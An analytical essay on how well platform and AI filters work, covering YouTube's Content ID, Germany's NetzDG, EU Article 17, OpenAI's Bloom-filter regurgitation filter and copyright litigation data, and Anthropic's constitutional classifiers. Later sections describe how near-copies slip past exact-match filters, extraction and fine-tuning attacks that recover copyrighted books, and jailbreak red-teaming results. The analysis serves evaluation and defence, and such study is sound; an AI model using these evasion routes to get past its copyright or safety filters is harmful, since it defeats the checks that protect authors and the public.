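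AI companies would find it harder to reproduce the revenue that helped Content ID grow. A copyright owner can leave a copied song on YouTube and collect advertising money, but AI companies have no widely used system for paying an author each time a chatbot reproduces a page. Blocking the page avoids a possible legal claim but earns neither side any money. The law and contract terms may therefore influence the quality of an AI company's filter more than they influenced the quality of YouTube's.

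Compliance theatre could also be harder to detect at an AI company. BMG's agent could watch BitTorrent from outside and count infringements that Cox ignored. Outsiders can test a chatbot with their own requests, but they can't see what it tells other people. To learn how well a filter works in ordinary use, they would need the company's logs, including the answers the filter failed to block.

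## How often platform filters block lawful material and miss unlawful material

When few uploads are unlawful, most of what a platform filter blocks can be lawful, as with the AI filter in the earlier example. If 100 of 1,000,000 uploads are unlawful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of the lawful ones blocks 95 unlawful uploads and about 4,000 lawful ones, so only about 2% of the uploads it blocks are unlawful.

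If $\pi$ is the share of uploads that are unlawful, $s$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of lawful uploads that it wrongly flags, the share of blocks that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Even if the filter caught all 100 unlawful uploads, only 2.4% of its blocks would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one lawful upload in 10,000. The same filter's blocks are correct much more often when the material it targets is common.

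| Unlawful uploads per million | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 500 | 475 | 3,998 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 3,600 | 96% |

The middle row is close to a real case. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* (Griffin) cites Facebook's estimate, based on random samples, that 0.05% of viewed posts contain hate speech. Copied music is much more common. Arnórsson and colleagues estimate that at least half of all YouTube videos contain music, so a music filter's mistakes are more likely to have a cause other than rarity.

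### Why a platform can live with wrong blocks

Section 512 gives US platforms more reason to worry about leaving up infringing material than about removing lawful material. *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) reports that critics saw the same imbalance in German law, which has no penalty for deleting legal posts. The legal scholar Jack Balkin calls the resulting removal of lawful material "collateral censorship".

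Suppose leaving up an unlawful upload costs the platform $L$, and removing a lawful one costs it $c$. If the chance that an upload is unlawful is $p$, the platform saves money by removing it whenever

$$pL > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad p > \frac{c}{L+c}.$$

Suppose each unlawful item left up costs the platform $1,000 in liability, and each lawful item blocked costs it $10 in annoyed users. The platform then does best to remove anything with more than about a 1% chance of being unlawful. Even the filter in the first example is worth running, because it avoids $95,000 in liability and costs $40,000 in annoyed users, although 98% of its blocks are wrong. This calculation excludes the uploaders' losses.

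Platforms will remove less if the law lowers $L$, for instance by excusing isolated mistakes, or raises $c$ by holding platforms responsible for wrongful removals. European lawmakers have tried both approaches.

### Errors in takedown notices

Some of the best-known figures on copyright errors concern takedown notices, not filters. The two are related because large copyright owners use software to search for copies and send notices in bulk. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017) found high percentages of questionable notices in two studies, with mistakes by both software and people.

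The larger sample came from Google Search. According to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, the researchers examined about 1,800 of the 108 million takedown requests that Google received over six months in 2013. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that nearly 5% of the requests targeted the wrong material, which would amount to roughly five million mistaken requests in half a year, and that another 24% raised other concerns, such as a possible fair use defence.

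The 28% figure therefore includes both clear errors and cases that a court might decide either way. A mistaken request also does no damage unless Google acts on it. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices came from an archive made up mostly of notices sent to Google, so the figure cannot describe takedowns in general. This objection is fair, but it does not undermine the estimate for Google Search.

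### What YouTube's dispute figures can show

In 2025, uploaders disputed nearly 13 million (0.51%) of the roughly 2.5 billion Content ID claims. Between eight and nine million of those disputes (67%) ended in their favour. The rates were similar in the first half of 2021, when uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims and won 60% of the disputes.

YouTube has presented the low level of disputes as a good sign, particularly for its automatic tools. But when it published its first copyright transparency report in December 2021, Paul Keller of the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam took the same data as proof of over-blocking. The digital rights group EFF also disagreed with YouTube's reading, arguing that ordinary users have neither the time nor the money to lobby for a better system and can't leave in protest because YouTube has no real rival.

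A low dispute rate would show that a filter is accurate only if most uploaders who received wrongful copyright claims disputed them, and many have little reason to. A claim usually leaves the video online and sends its advertising revenue to the claimant, which hardly matters to an uploader who never expected any. Uploaders who do care have to understand copyright well enough to object, and if they persist, they may face a formal removal request and a strike.

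A successful dispute doesn't necessarily show that the claim was wrong either, because disputes also succeed when the claimant never responds. In a study of 29 disputed claims that Arnórsson and colleagues cite, claimants withdrew eight and never answered the other 21. Some of the silent claimants may have been wrong, and others may have decided that a few cents of revenue didn't justify a reply.

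### Testing Content ID with known recordings

Arnórsson and colleagues avoided these problems by preparing 15,740 blank-screen test videos set to music whose legal status they had researched. They uploaded the videos privately and recorded which ones Content ID flagged.

One group contained 4,000 copyrighted commercial recordings. Content ID missed 45% of them. When it flagged a recording, it identified it correctly 97.9% of the time. A second group contained 790 recordings of freely licensed performances of classical works no longer under copyright. YouTube's own rules exclude such recordings from Content ID, so the system should have flagged none of them, but it flagged 359, or about 45%.

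The software was good at recognizing music in both groups. In the classical group, 93% of the flags named the right composition, but all of them matched it to the wrong recording. For example, a 1960s performance of a Bach suite might match a commercial release from 2010. Much of the remaining trouble came from the information that copyright owners supply. YouTube does not ask them when a copyright expires. One claimant, which appeared in 19% of the classical flags, had listed a work by Haydn as Bartók's, although Bartók was born 72 years after Haydn died.

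National differences in copyright caused further errors. For a third group, the researchers chose 630 compositions from the early twentieth century that were still protected in the EU, some of which had lost protection in the US. Of the claims on compositions no longer protected in the US, 49% still covered the US. Owners seem to set the territory for a composer's whole catalogue instead of checking each piece.

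Missed recordings mostly belonged to smaller labels. For a song of average popularity, Content ID flagged about 90% of recordings from the three major labels and 58% from independents. Some independent labels have no access to Content ID, and others may have decided it wasn't worth the fee, so a missing flag doesn't always mean the filter failed. Either way, the copy stays up and earns nothing for its owner.

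Classical music is unusually hard for filters because many performances of the same piece sound alike, so the 45% false alarm rate doesn't represent lawful uploads in general, most of which contain no classical music. The audit also left out fair use, where a filter would probably do worse. Even so, such frequent errors in a whole genre make it hard to believe that only 0.51% of claims are disputed because the rest are correct.

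### Germany's hate speech law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is a test of whether heavy fines lead platforms to delete too much. From January 2018, it required social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and usually to decide harder cases within a week. Fines could reach €50 million. Platforms had to act only on complaints and did not have to use filters, so the law is evidence more about the effect of fines than about how accurately filters work.

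Early results did not support the fear of mass deletion. Echikson and Knodt found that in the first six months the removal rate for reported posts ranged from 10.8% at Twitter to 21.2% at Facebook. A government evaluation that the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament, published in 2020 found an average removal rate of about 20% and no signs of over-blocking.

A low removal rate doesn't show that the removals were correct. If only 10% of the reported posts were illegal and a platform removed 20%, at least half of its removals would be wrong. One company told the government's expert that 95% of its reported posts were obviously illegal, while another put its share at 8.69%. According to the evaluation, the data allowed no judgement on the quality of the companies' decisions.

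The official figures also left out a great deal, because Facebook made its NetzDG complaint form hard to use and preferred to delete posts under its own rules. This kept those decisions outside the law and its fines. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, concluded that the companies' reports were not a suitable basis for developing the law further.

*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (The Future of Free Speech, 2024) examined comments deleted from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Of the 1,276,731 comments collected, 43,497 disappeared within two weeks in the summer of 2023. Lawyers judged that 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments in the German samples had been legal. Across the whole study, an average of more than 56% of the deleted comments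 were ordinary expressions of opinion.

Those percentages are weak evidence that NetzDG caused the deletions. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the owner of the page or the commenter had removed a comment. Platforms also ban spam and many kinds of abuse that are legal. In Sweden, where NetzDG doesn't apply, 94.6% of deleted comments were legal too. The share of all comments that were deleted fits the theory of over-removal on YouTube, where it was 11.5% in Germany and 4.1% in Sweden, but not on Facebook, where it was under 0.6% in both countries and highest in France.

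Economists have instead studied what users posted after Germany's law took effect. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared Twitter users in Germany who followed right-wing populist parties with similar users elsewhere, mainly in Austria. Under the law, the German users posted about 10% fewer hateful tweets on subjects such as migration, or roughly one fewer insulting tweet per user every two months. Their tweets on other subjects did not change, which suggests that the law had not made them more cautious in general. The study could not determine how much of the drop came from deletion and how much from self-censorship, and it had no measure of wrongful removals.

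*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, also found that posts became less hateful and that hate crimes against refugees fell. People used the moderated platforms more after the law, which suggests that wrongful deletions had not become a serious nuisance. *Moderating Without Censuring*, by Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, concluded that the law had reduced hate without harming public debate. But the civil society groups Griffin interviewed had noticed little effect on the amount or visibility of hate speech.

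The design of the fines may explain why platforms did not delete everything. NetzDG penalized systematic failures, so a wrong decision about one post did not lead to a fine. By September 2021 only one fine had become final, which Facebook paid for errors in a compliance report, not for leaving up illegal posts. In the terms used above, Germany kept $L$ low for any single post but threatened a large penalty for systematic failures.

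### Filtering with safeguards in the EU

Unlike NetzDG, Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive in practice requires large platforms to filter uploads. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul its central provisions, arguing that screening uploads in advance would violate freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed that the rule restricted expression but upheld it, finding that the directive contained enough safeguards for lawful uploads.

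The most important safeguard is Article 17(7), under which cooperation between platforms and copyright owners must not make lawful uploads unavailable, including quotations, criticism and parody. The Court noted that platforms need only make their "best efforts" to block infringing works, but must actually keep lawful material available. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would therefore be incompatible with freedom of expression. The Court added that platforms cannot be required to block an upload if they would need to make an independent legal assessment to know whether it was unlawful. Users must have a way to complain in addition to the protection these limits provide.

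In principle, the ruling makes a wrongful block as serious as a missed infringement, but its effect depends on national law and enforcement. Germany's statute is unusually concrete. It presumes that certain short extracts, including up to 15 seconds of film or audio, are lawful if the user combines them with other material, and the platform must generally leave them up while it handles a complaint. The rules are less clear elsewhere. Communia's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026) identifies gaps in how member states have implemented the directive and finds only limited harmonization of the exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. A platform operating across the EU therefore has no single definition of the parodies it must protect.

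The Content ID audit, whose uploads began more than a year after the ruling, suggests that YouTube falls short of the Court's standard. Content ID flagged nearly half of a set of freely usable recordings, so it did not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material. But almost all the claimants chose to collect advertising revenue, which would have left the videos available. Article 17(7) concerns availability, so a platform might comply with it while directing a performer's income to an unrelated claimant.

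Parody raises a different problem because the copied material may be identical in a lawful and an unlawful upload. De Cock (2025), in *From Upload to Output Filters?*, argues that filters can't judge such uses, and that AI output filters would be even less able to do so than upload filters. A platform can see at least part of the context in which someone publishes a clip, while an AI company would have to block a passage before the user had done anything with it. De Cock lobbies for technology companies, among other clients, but that doesn't affect the argument about timing.

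Official evidence on Article 17 is late. In a staff paper, the European Commission covered only small and new services and postponed an overall assessment until June 2026 at the earliest. In May 2026, it invited evidence on how well the copyright directive was working (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*). The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament in July that it was still preparing the review. A proposal for new legislation could follow in 2027, according to OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European Copyright Law*.

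### Copies that get past the filter

Removing a video does little good if someone can post it again. Echikson and Knodt cite a 2018 Counter Extremism Project study of ISIS videos on YouTube. The Project, a campaign group, also supported their research. The study found that 91% of the videos had been uploaded more than once and that 24% stayed online for over two hours. The first draft of NetzDG would have required platforms to stop re-uploads of material already found illegal. Legislators dropped that duty after objections from the industry and free speech groups, so each new copy needed a new complaint.

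Matching software recognizes degraded copies fairly well. Google engineers tested a system similar to Content ID in 2007, and Arnórsson and colleagues use the results to estimate how often such software can recognize a recording it already has on file. The estimates range from about 90% for ten-second snippets of degraded audio to 99.7% for full tracks. Poor sound quality would explain only a small part of the 45% of protected recordings that Content ID missed. Missing reference files and owners who don't take part probably explain much more. The tests are old, though, and degraded audio differs from audio that someone has altered on purpose.

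Hate speech often has no original to match, so platforms have to classify new wording. Griffin reports an estimate by former Facebook employees that the company deleted only about 5% of the hate speech on its site, and leaked internal documents gave similarly low figures. In public reports covering April to September 2023, however, Meta said it had found between 88.8% and 94.8% of the content it acted on before any user complained. Both sets of figures could be true, because Meta's percentage counts only content it acted on, so posts that everyone missed don't lower it. An AI company could publish a similarly flattering statistic about its output filter.

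### The case for filtering anyway

Defenders of filters first cite the volume of material that platforms handle. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Watching all of it once would take 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and checking who owned the music would take more time. Google removed more than 853 million YouTube comments in the first three months of 2023. Filters also act early, whereas a notice arrives after people have had time to watch and copy the material.

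Human judgement isn't obviously more accurate at this scale. TorrentFreak reported that in 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of the Content ID claims made by hand and 0.54% of the automatic ones. People may handle the harder cases, which would explain some of the gap. But YouTube's reviewers also judged that more than 6% of the removal requests submitted through its public web form in 2025 were likely false claims of ownership. A platform that switched off its filter would rely more on such forms and on notices like those in the Google Search study.

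The defence is strongest for material that is unlawful wherever it appears, such as a known image of child sexual abuse. Once the filter correctly recognizes the image, there is almost nothing left to decide, and the mistakes are mainly false matches, which engineers can measure and reduce. A correct match to a song still leaves open whether the copyright has expired, who owns it in which country, and whether the upload is a parody. Content ID scores high for recognition but poorly for legal accuracy, and better fingerprinting would improve only its recognition.

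## How well filters keep models from reproducing protected text

Written text is easier to match than music. Exact copies of a paragraph have the same words in the same order, so software can find them without judging similarity, as it must with two different recordings of a Bach suite. Scale is the harder problem for an AI company, because training data can run to trillions of words and the filter has to check each answer while the model is still producing it.

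### How a Bloom filter recognizes copied text

The Bloom filter that OpenAI described in September 2026 avoids this problem by recording which sequences of words belong to a set without storing the words themselves. A Bloom filter starts as a row of $m$ bits, all 0. To add a sequence, say 20 consecutive words from a novel, the software applies $k$ hash functions, fixed formulas that each turn any text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those $k$ positions to 1.

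To check an answer, the software computes the same $k$ positions for each run of 20 words and reads the bits there. If any bit is 0, the sequence cannot be in the set, because adding it would have changed that bit to 1. If all the bits are 1, the sequence is probably in the set, but other sequences may have changed those bits by coincidence. The filter therefore never misses an exact sequence the company has stored, but it sometimes flags one that the company hasn't stored.

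How often it does so depends on how full the row is. After the company has added $n$ sequences, the chance that any given bit is still 0 is about $e^{-kn/m}$. A false alarm needs $k$ bits that are all 1, so

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

If a company stores a billion sequences at 10 bits each, the row takes up only 1.25 gigabytes, and with seven hash functions about 0.8% of checks on text outside the set raise a false alarm. That rate is far too high, because a 500-word answer contains about 480 runs of 20 words, so almost every answer would trigger at least one false alarm. A little more memory solves this problem, as the table shows. Its last column assumes that false alarms are independent.

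| Bits per sequence | Memory for a billion sequences | Hash functions | False alarms per check | 500-word answers with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 GB | 7 | 0.8% | 98% |
| 20 | 2.5 GB | 14 | 0.007% | 3% |
| 30 | 3.75 GB | 21 | 0.00006% | 0.03% |

A Bloom filter with more memory raises fewer false alarms and still catches every stored sequence, whereas many safety filters can reduce false alarms only by letting more harmful material through.

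More memory doesn't keep a filter from blocking correctly matched text that the user may lawfully have, such as a sentence from a novel quoted in a student's essay. OpenAI fills its filter with sequences that its models tend to repeat, which can include famous public-domain speeches. The filter will block those too unless someone removes them from the list. As with Content ID, a match doesn't show whether the use is lawful.

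### Copies that the filter misses

A Bloom filter is built to recognize only the sequences put into it, and OpenAI put in only a subset of its training data. The publishers suing the company have tried to find out how it chose that subset. Moreno (2026) reported in *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* that the plaintiffs describe the project as an internal effort to identify and block infringing outputs. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the New York Times, the Intercept and Ziff Davis, allege that OpenAI searched its training data for Times articles, kept the text that a model was likely to regurgitate, and dropped whatever scored below a threshold.

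It is sensible to fill a limited index with passages that tests have drawn out of the model, but the filter will let through any memorized passage that the tests missed. A new model may memorize different passages, so the company has to test again each time.

The filter can also miss a copy with small changes, because changing one word alters every 20-word run that contains it. If a model reproduces a page but gets one word in every 15 wrong, no 20-word run will match, even though the text is still very close to the original. Checking shorter runs would catch more of these near-copies but also flag more ordinary phrases. OpenAI's description doesn't give the length it uses.

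In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy of the training text, and found that memorized content still got through in slightly altered form. Copyright law doesn't excuse a copy because a few words differ, so a filter can work as designed and still allow infringing text.

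Filters that check output against an index of training data also leave a gap for news sites. ChatGPT can fetch web pages while answering, and the index won't contain an article published that morning.

### Training a model to memorize less

Training-level measures have to work against the basic method of pretraining, which rewards the model for predicting the exact next word. For a passage of $T$ words, training tries to reduce

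$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The sum reaches zero only if the model predicts every word with certainty, which amounts to reciting the passage. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the authors' brief against OpenAI, quotes a company presentation as saying that this objective made its "models want to regurgitate".

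OpenAI answers that it judges pretraining by the model's error on text held back from training, where memorized passages don't help. That is a good reason not to want memorization, but the held-back text only measures progress. The training text changes the model's parameters, so a passage that appears often enough still pushes the model towards memorizing it.

Models reproduce training text less often when duplicates are removed from the data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Over that range, the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies, so halving the copies would cut how often models reproduce the sequence to about an eighth.

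In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained models on web text with and without its duplicates. When the duplicates were left in, more than 1% of the models' unprompted output was copied word for word from training data. Removing them cut memorized output tenfold. These models were much smaller than today's, so the tenfold figure may not carry over, but it is well established that de-duplication reduces memorization.

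The models that Lee and colleagues trained on de-duplicated data also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to remove duplicates regardless of legal incentives, so de-duplication is the training-level measure that a safe harbor for filters is least likely to displace.

De-duplication normally leaves one copy of each text. It also works poorly on famous passages, which appear inside thousands of otherwise different reviews and blog posts. For its later models, OpenAI added a technique that searches for repeated phrases as well as repeated documents. Leaving a work out altogether is more reliable, if no other site has copied it. In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that it had used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' web domains, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*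 (2026).

Limiting repeated passes over the training data works on the same principle as de-duplication. If a passage occurs $d$ times in the data and training goes through the data $E$ times, the model is trained on the passage $dE$ times, so a second pass has much the same effect as a second copy.

OpenAI also uses two forms of regularization, the general name for techniques that discourage overfitting. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step, so the model can't rely on a few parameters to hold one odd sentence. Weight decay keeps pulling the parameters $\theta_i$ towards zero. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

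$$\text{training error} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

A pattern that recurs across millions of texts reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty, but a detail found in only one text usually doesn't. Both techniques are standard in machine learning and have many benefits unrelated to copyright. OpenAI gives no figures for how much either reduces memorization in its models.

Refusal training covers some cases the filter misses. A model that recognizes a request for a protected chapter can decline it even if the user wants a translation, which would share no English word sequence with the original. The filter can catch a copied passage that nobody asked for. OpenAI calls its refusal training "enormously successful" based on internal tests, but has not published the scores.

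### How often copied text reaches ordinary users

The litigation against OpenAI has produced the best available counts of regurgitation in everyday use. Most come from a sample of 20 million conversations, which Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025) dates to between December 2022 and November 2024. The newest model at issue in the authors' case is GPT-4o mini, so the counts describe products now at least two years old. All the figures in the table, including those from the plaintiffs' experts, come from OpenAI's two summary judgment briefs.

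| Who searched | What they looked for | Result | Equivalent to one conversation in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 14 cases in 20 million conversations | 1.4 million |
| Authors' side | The authors' books | 31 cases in 108 million conversations | 3.5 million |
| OpenAI's expert | The publishers' articles | 24 cases in 20 million conversations | 830,000 |
| Experts for the Times and the Daily News papers | Those papers' articles | 0.00011% | 910,000 |
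| Expert for Ziff Davis | Its articles | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting | Its articles | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| Expert for the Intercept | Its articles | 0.000002% | 50 million |

These rates do not all have the same denominator. The 20 million conversations contained 95 million outputs, and OpenAI mentions that larger number just before giving a rate of 0.00007% for books, but that rate is per conversation. Per output, it would be about one in 6.8 million. The Intercept's rate would mean less than half a case in 20 million conversations, so its expert must have searched a larger sample or counted something else.

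More importantly, the denominators include conversations about unrelated topics such as recipes, homework and computer code, so the rates are weak evidence of what happens when someone asks about one of these books. A tiny rate can also still mean many cases. For every billion conversations, OpenAI's own counts imply about 700 cases involving the 212 books and 1,200 involving the publishers' articles. Those figures exclude works by other authors.

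The copied passages were short, however. Of the 14 from books, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. For news, OpenAI puts the longest verbatim passages at 29 and 43 words. Reading 122 words of a novel is no substitute for buying it, so on these figures ordinary use of ChatGPT did very little to replace the originals, at least by verbatim copying.

### The publishers' objections to the sample

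News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all. They allege that the company deleted or replaced about a tenth of the conversations selected for the sample, and that the resulting sample has too few in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. They also complain that the first version had 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per conversation. The court called that version "unusable", and OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions in January 2026.

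The replacements alone could hardly overturn the result. Even if the missing tenth had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be only about 1.9 times the reported one. The redactions are harder to assess. The publishers say that even the second version hides some of their names and web domains, which hampers searches. A redacted word can also make a search for exact text miss a match, just as a changed word lets copied text past a Bloom filter. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says that it removed or masked private information to protect its users.

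The sample also covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT. Other companies build products on OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API), and News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of the API logs. If so, nobody can make the same count for those products.

The authors claim more broadly, in a heading of the Class Plaintiffs' brief, that the models reproduce their works to end users, but most of the passage under that heading is blacked out in the public version. OpenAI maintains that the authors have admitted ChatGPT doesn't provide even excerpts of their books. Until the evidence is public, the most specific figure from the authors' side is their count of 31 cases, which only OpenAI has reported.

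### How much of this the filter achieves

The low rates reflect all of OpenAI's safeguards together. The share of conversations that end in regurgitation is roughly

$$q \times s \times (1 - f),$$

where $q$ is the share in which the user's request could lead to a protected passage, $s$ is the chance that the model has memorized it and would produce it, and $f$ is the share of those cases that refusals and filters stop. The litigation measured only the product. OpenAI's count for news articles puts it at 1.2 in a million.

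In an invented example, a model reproduces protected articles in 1.2 of every million conversations. Without refusals and filters, it would do so in 12% of the conversations that could lead to one. Refusals and filters are then stopping 90% of cases if one conversation in 10,000 could lead to a protected article, but none if only one in 100,000 could.

Comparing logs from before and after OpenAI introduced the filter would help show how well it works. The court ordered the company to produce 88 million pre-filter logs from two collections, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Adding the 20 million sample gives 108 million, the number the authors' side searched, so their larger sample probably came from these sets.

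If it is, and if both sides counted the same way, the 88 million older logs contained about 17 cases, or one in 5.2 million. Regurgitation of these books would then have been rarer before the filter than in the later sample. A filter can't plausibly have increased regurgitation, so the two sides probably used different search methods, or people were using ChatGPT differently in its first months. Either way, these numbers don't support the idea that the filter produced a large drop.

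A cleaner test would run the same prompts through the same model with the filter on and off. OpenAI could easily do this and may have done something similar, since the News Plaintiffs describe a series of internal evaluations under Project Giraffe. The plaintiffs asked for the evaluations made after the lawsuits began, but the court refused for now.

### When someone sets out to extract a text

Experts on both sides of the OpenAI litigation also tried to make the models reproduce protected text. In the authors' case, more than 5.3 million prompts yielded at most 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. In the news case, OpenAI's expert targeted 19 articles with adversarial prompts and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content. The expert found no regurgitation in 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles.

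Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some on models that the public can't use. OpenAI says they got partial copies of less than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and that these copies contained, on average, less than 4.4% of the article. That could still be many articles. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, and 2.6% of those would be more than 150,000.

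Researchers outside the litigation have recovered far more. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering 95.8% of one book nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, reports that after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

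GPT-4o is also one of the models in the authors' lawsuit, so the contrast with 0.62% is striking, but part of it comes from different measurements. The 0.62% is the longest unbroken run of words, while the 85–90% adds up text recovered in many pieces. Liu and colleagues say only that their longest single passages exceed 460 words, which may be well short of the 1,899 in the litigation. But pieces that add up to most of a book still copy most of it, so the longest run alone understates how much a model has stored.

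GPT-4.1 may have yielded only 4.0% of a book because it had memorized little or because its safeguards work well. The fine-tuning result makes the second explanation seem more likely, since it showed that GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same developer, had memorized long passages of books. If so, safeguards differ greatly in quality between companies, and a rule that only required a company to have safeguards would treat strong and weak ones alike.

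### Leaked text and stored text

The litigation counts and the extraction studies are compatible because they measure different things. The counts estimate how often people who are mostly using a model for other purposes receive copied text, and the extraction studies estimate how much copied text a model contains. A model can have most of a novel in its parameters and still reproduce a sentence of it only once in a million conversations.

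Leakage in ordinary use matters more to an author's sales than deliberate extraction does. Someone determined enough to extract a novel from a chatbot could find a pirated copy with much less effort, so the extraction studies are weak evidence of lost income. ChatGPT's combination of training, refusals and filters did well at preventing leakage in ordinary use, even allowing for the publishers' complaints about the sample.

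Text stored in a model matters more when the developer doesn't control how people use the model, as with open-weight models. A business that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes may also weaken the safeguards without meaning to. Stored text also matters under the Munich court's view that memorized lyrics are themselves copies.

Liu and colleagues argue that their findings undermine a key premise of recent fair use rulings, which relied on companies' measures to prevent reproduction. That is only partly right for *Bartz*, where the judge had already assumed that the models memorized the books. The findings do show that memorized text may remain extractable after a company adds safeguards, so a court that relies on a model not reproducing protected text is relying on those safeguards continuing to work.

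A law therefore has to specify whether it is meant to reduce leakage or stored text. The right test for leakage is a sample of real conversations with the product, and a company that passes with a filter alone has met the law's purpose. Testing for stored text requires access to the model with its filter off, which for most commercial models only the company can provide.

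## How well filters keep models from giving dangerous help

A filter for dangerous help has to work from an answer's meaning, because instructions for making a nerve agent can come in any wording or language. Developers use a classifier for this, a second AI model trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. Unlike a Bloom filter, a classifier can catch a dangerous answer that nobody has written before, but it is not guaranteed to catch any particular one.

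The case against rewarding filters depends partly on how much harm these classifiers prevent by themselves.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Anthropic has described its classifiers in unusual detail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model then wrote many requests and answers for each category, and the researchers had many of them translated or rephrased for variety. They used these examples to train one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers.

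The output classifier produces a new score after every token. If the tokens so far are $t_1, \ldots, t_k$, the score estimates

$$p_k = P(\text{the full answer is harmful} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_k),$$

and the software stops the answer as soon as $p_k$ rises above a threshold $\tau$. An answer gets through only if its highest score stays at or below $\tau$.

Users see the answer as the model writes it, so the software can't take back a dangerous passage that the classifier flags too late. One mistaken score is also enough to cut off a harmless answer, and the risk grows with the answer's length. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that reduces this risk by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't decide the outcome.

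A poorly chosen threshold can make a filter unusable. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype for maximum security that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. For a later version, they adjusted the thresholds and added many more examples of harmless content. That version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

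The often-quoted false alarm rate of 0.38% is for a filter that covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to their broader list, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate was about 1.74%. False alarms also affect some users more than others, as the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

### Attacks on the first version

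Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Someone without training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, and a universal jailbreak could let them get that help from a model.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a Claude model protected by the prototype, and 183 took an active part. Over two months, they spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The best single report contained five answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But this version of the classifier refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test shows what a classifier can do when many false alarms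 are acceptable.

Anthropic tested the practical version of its classifiers with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model with only its usual safety training, and 4.4% of the time once Anthropic added the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

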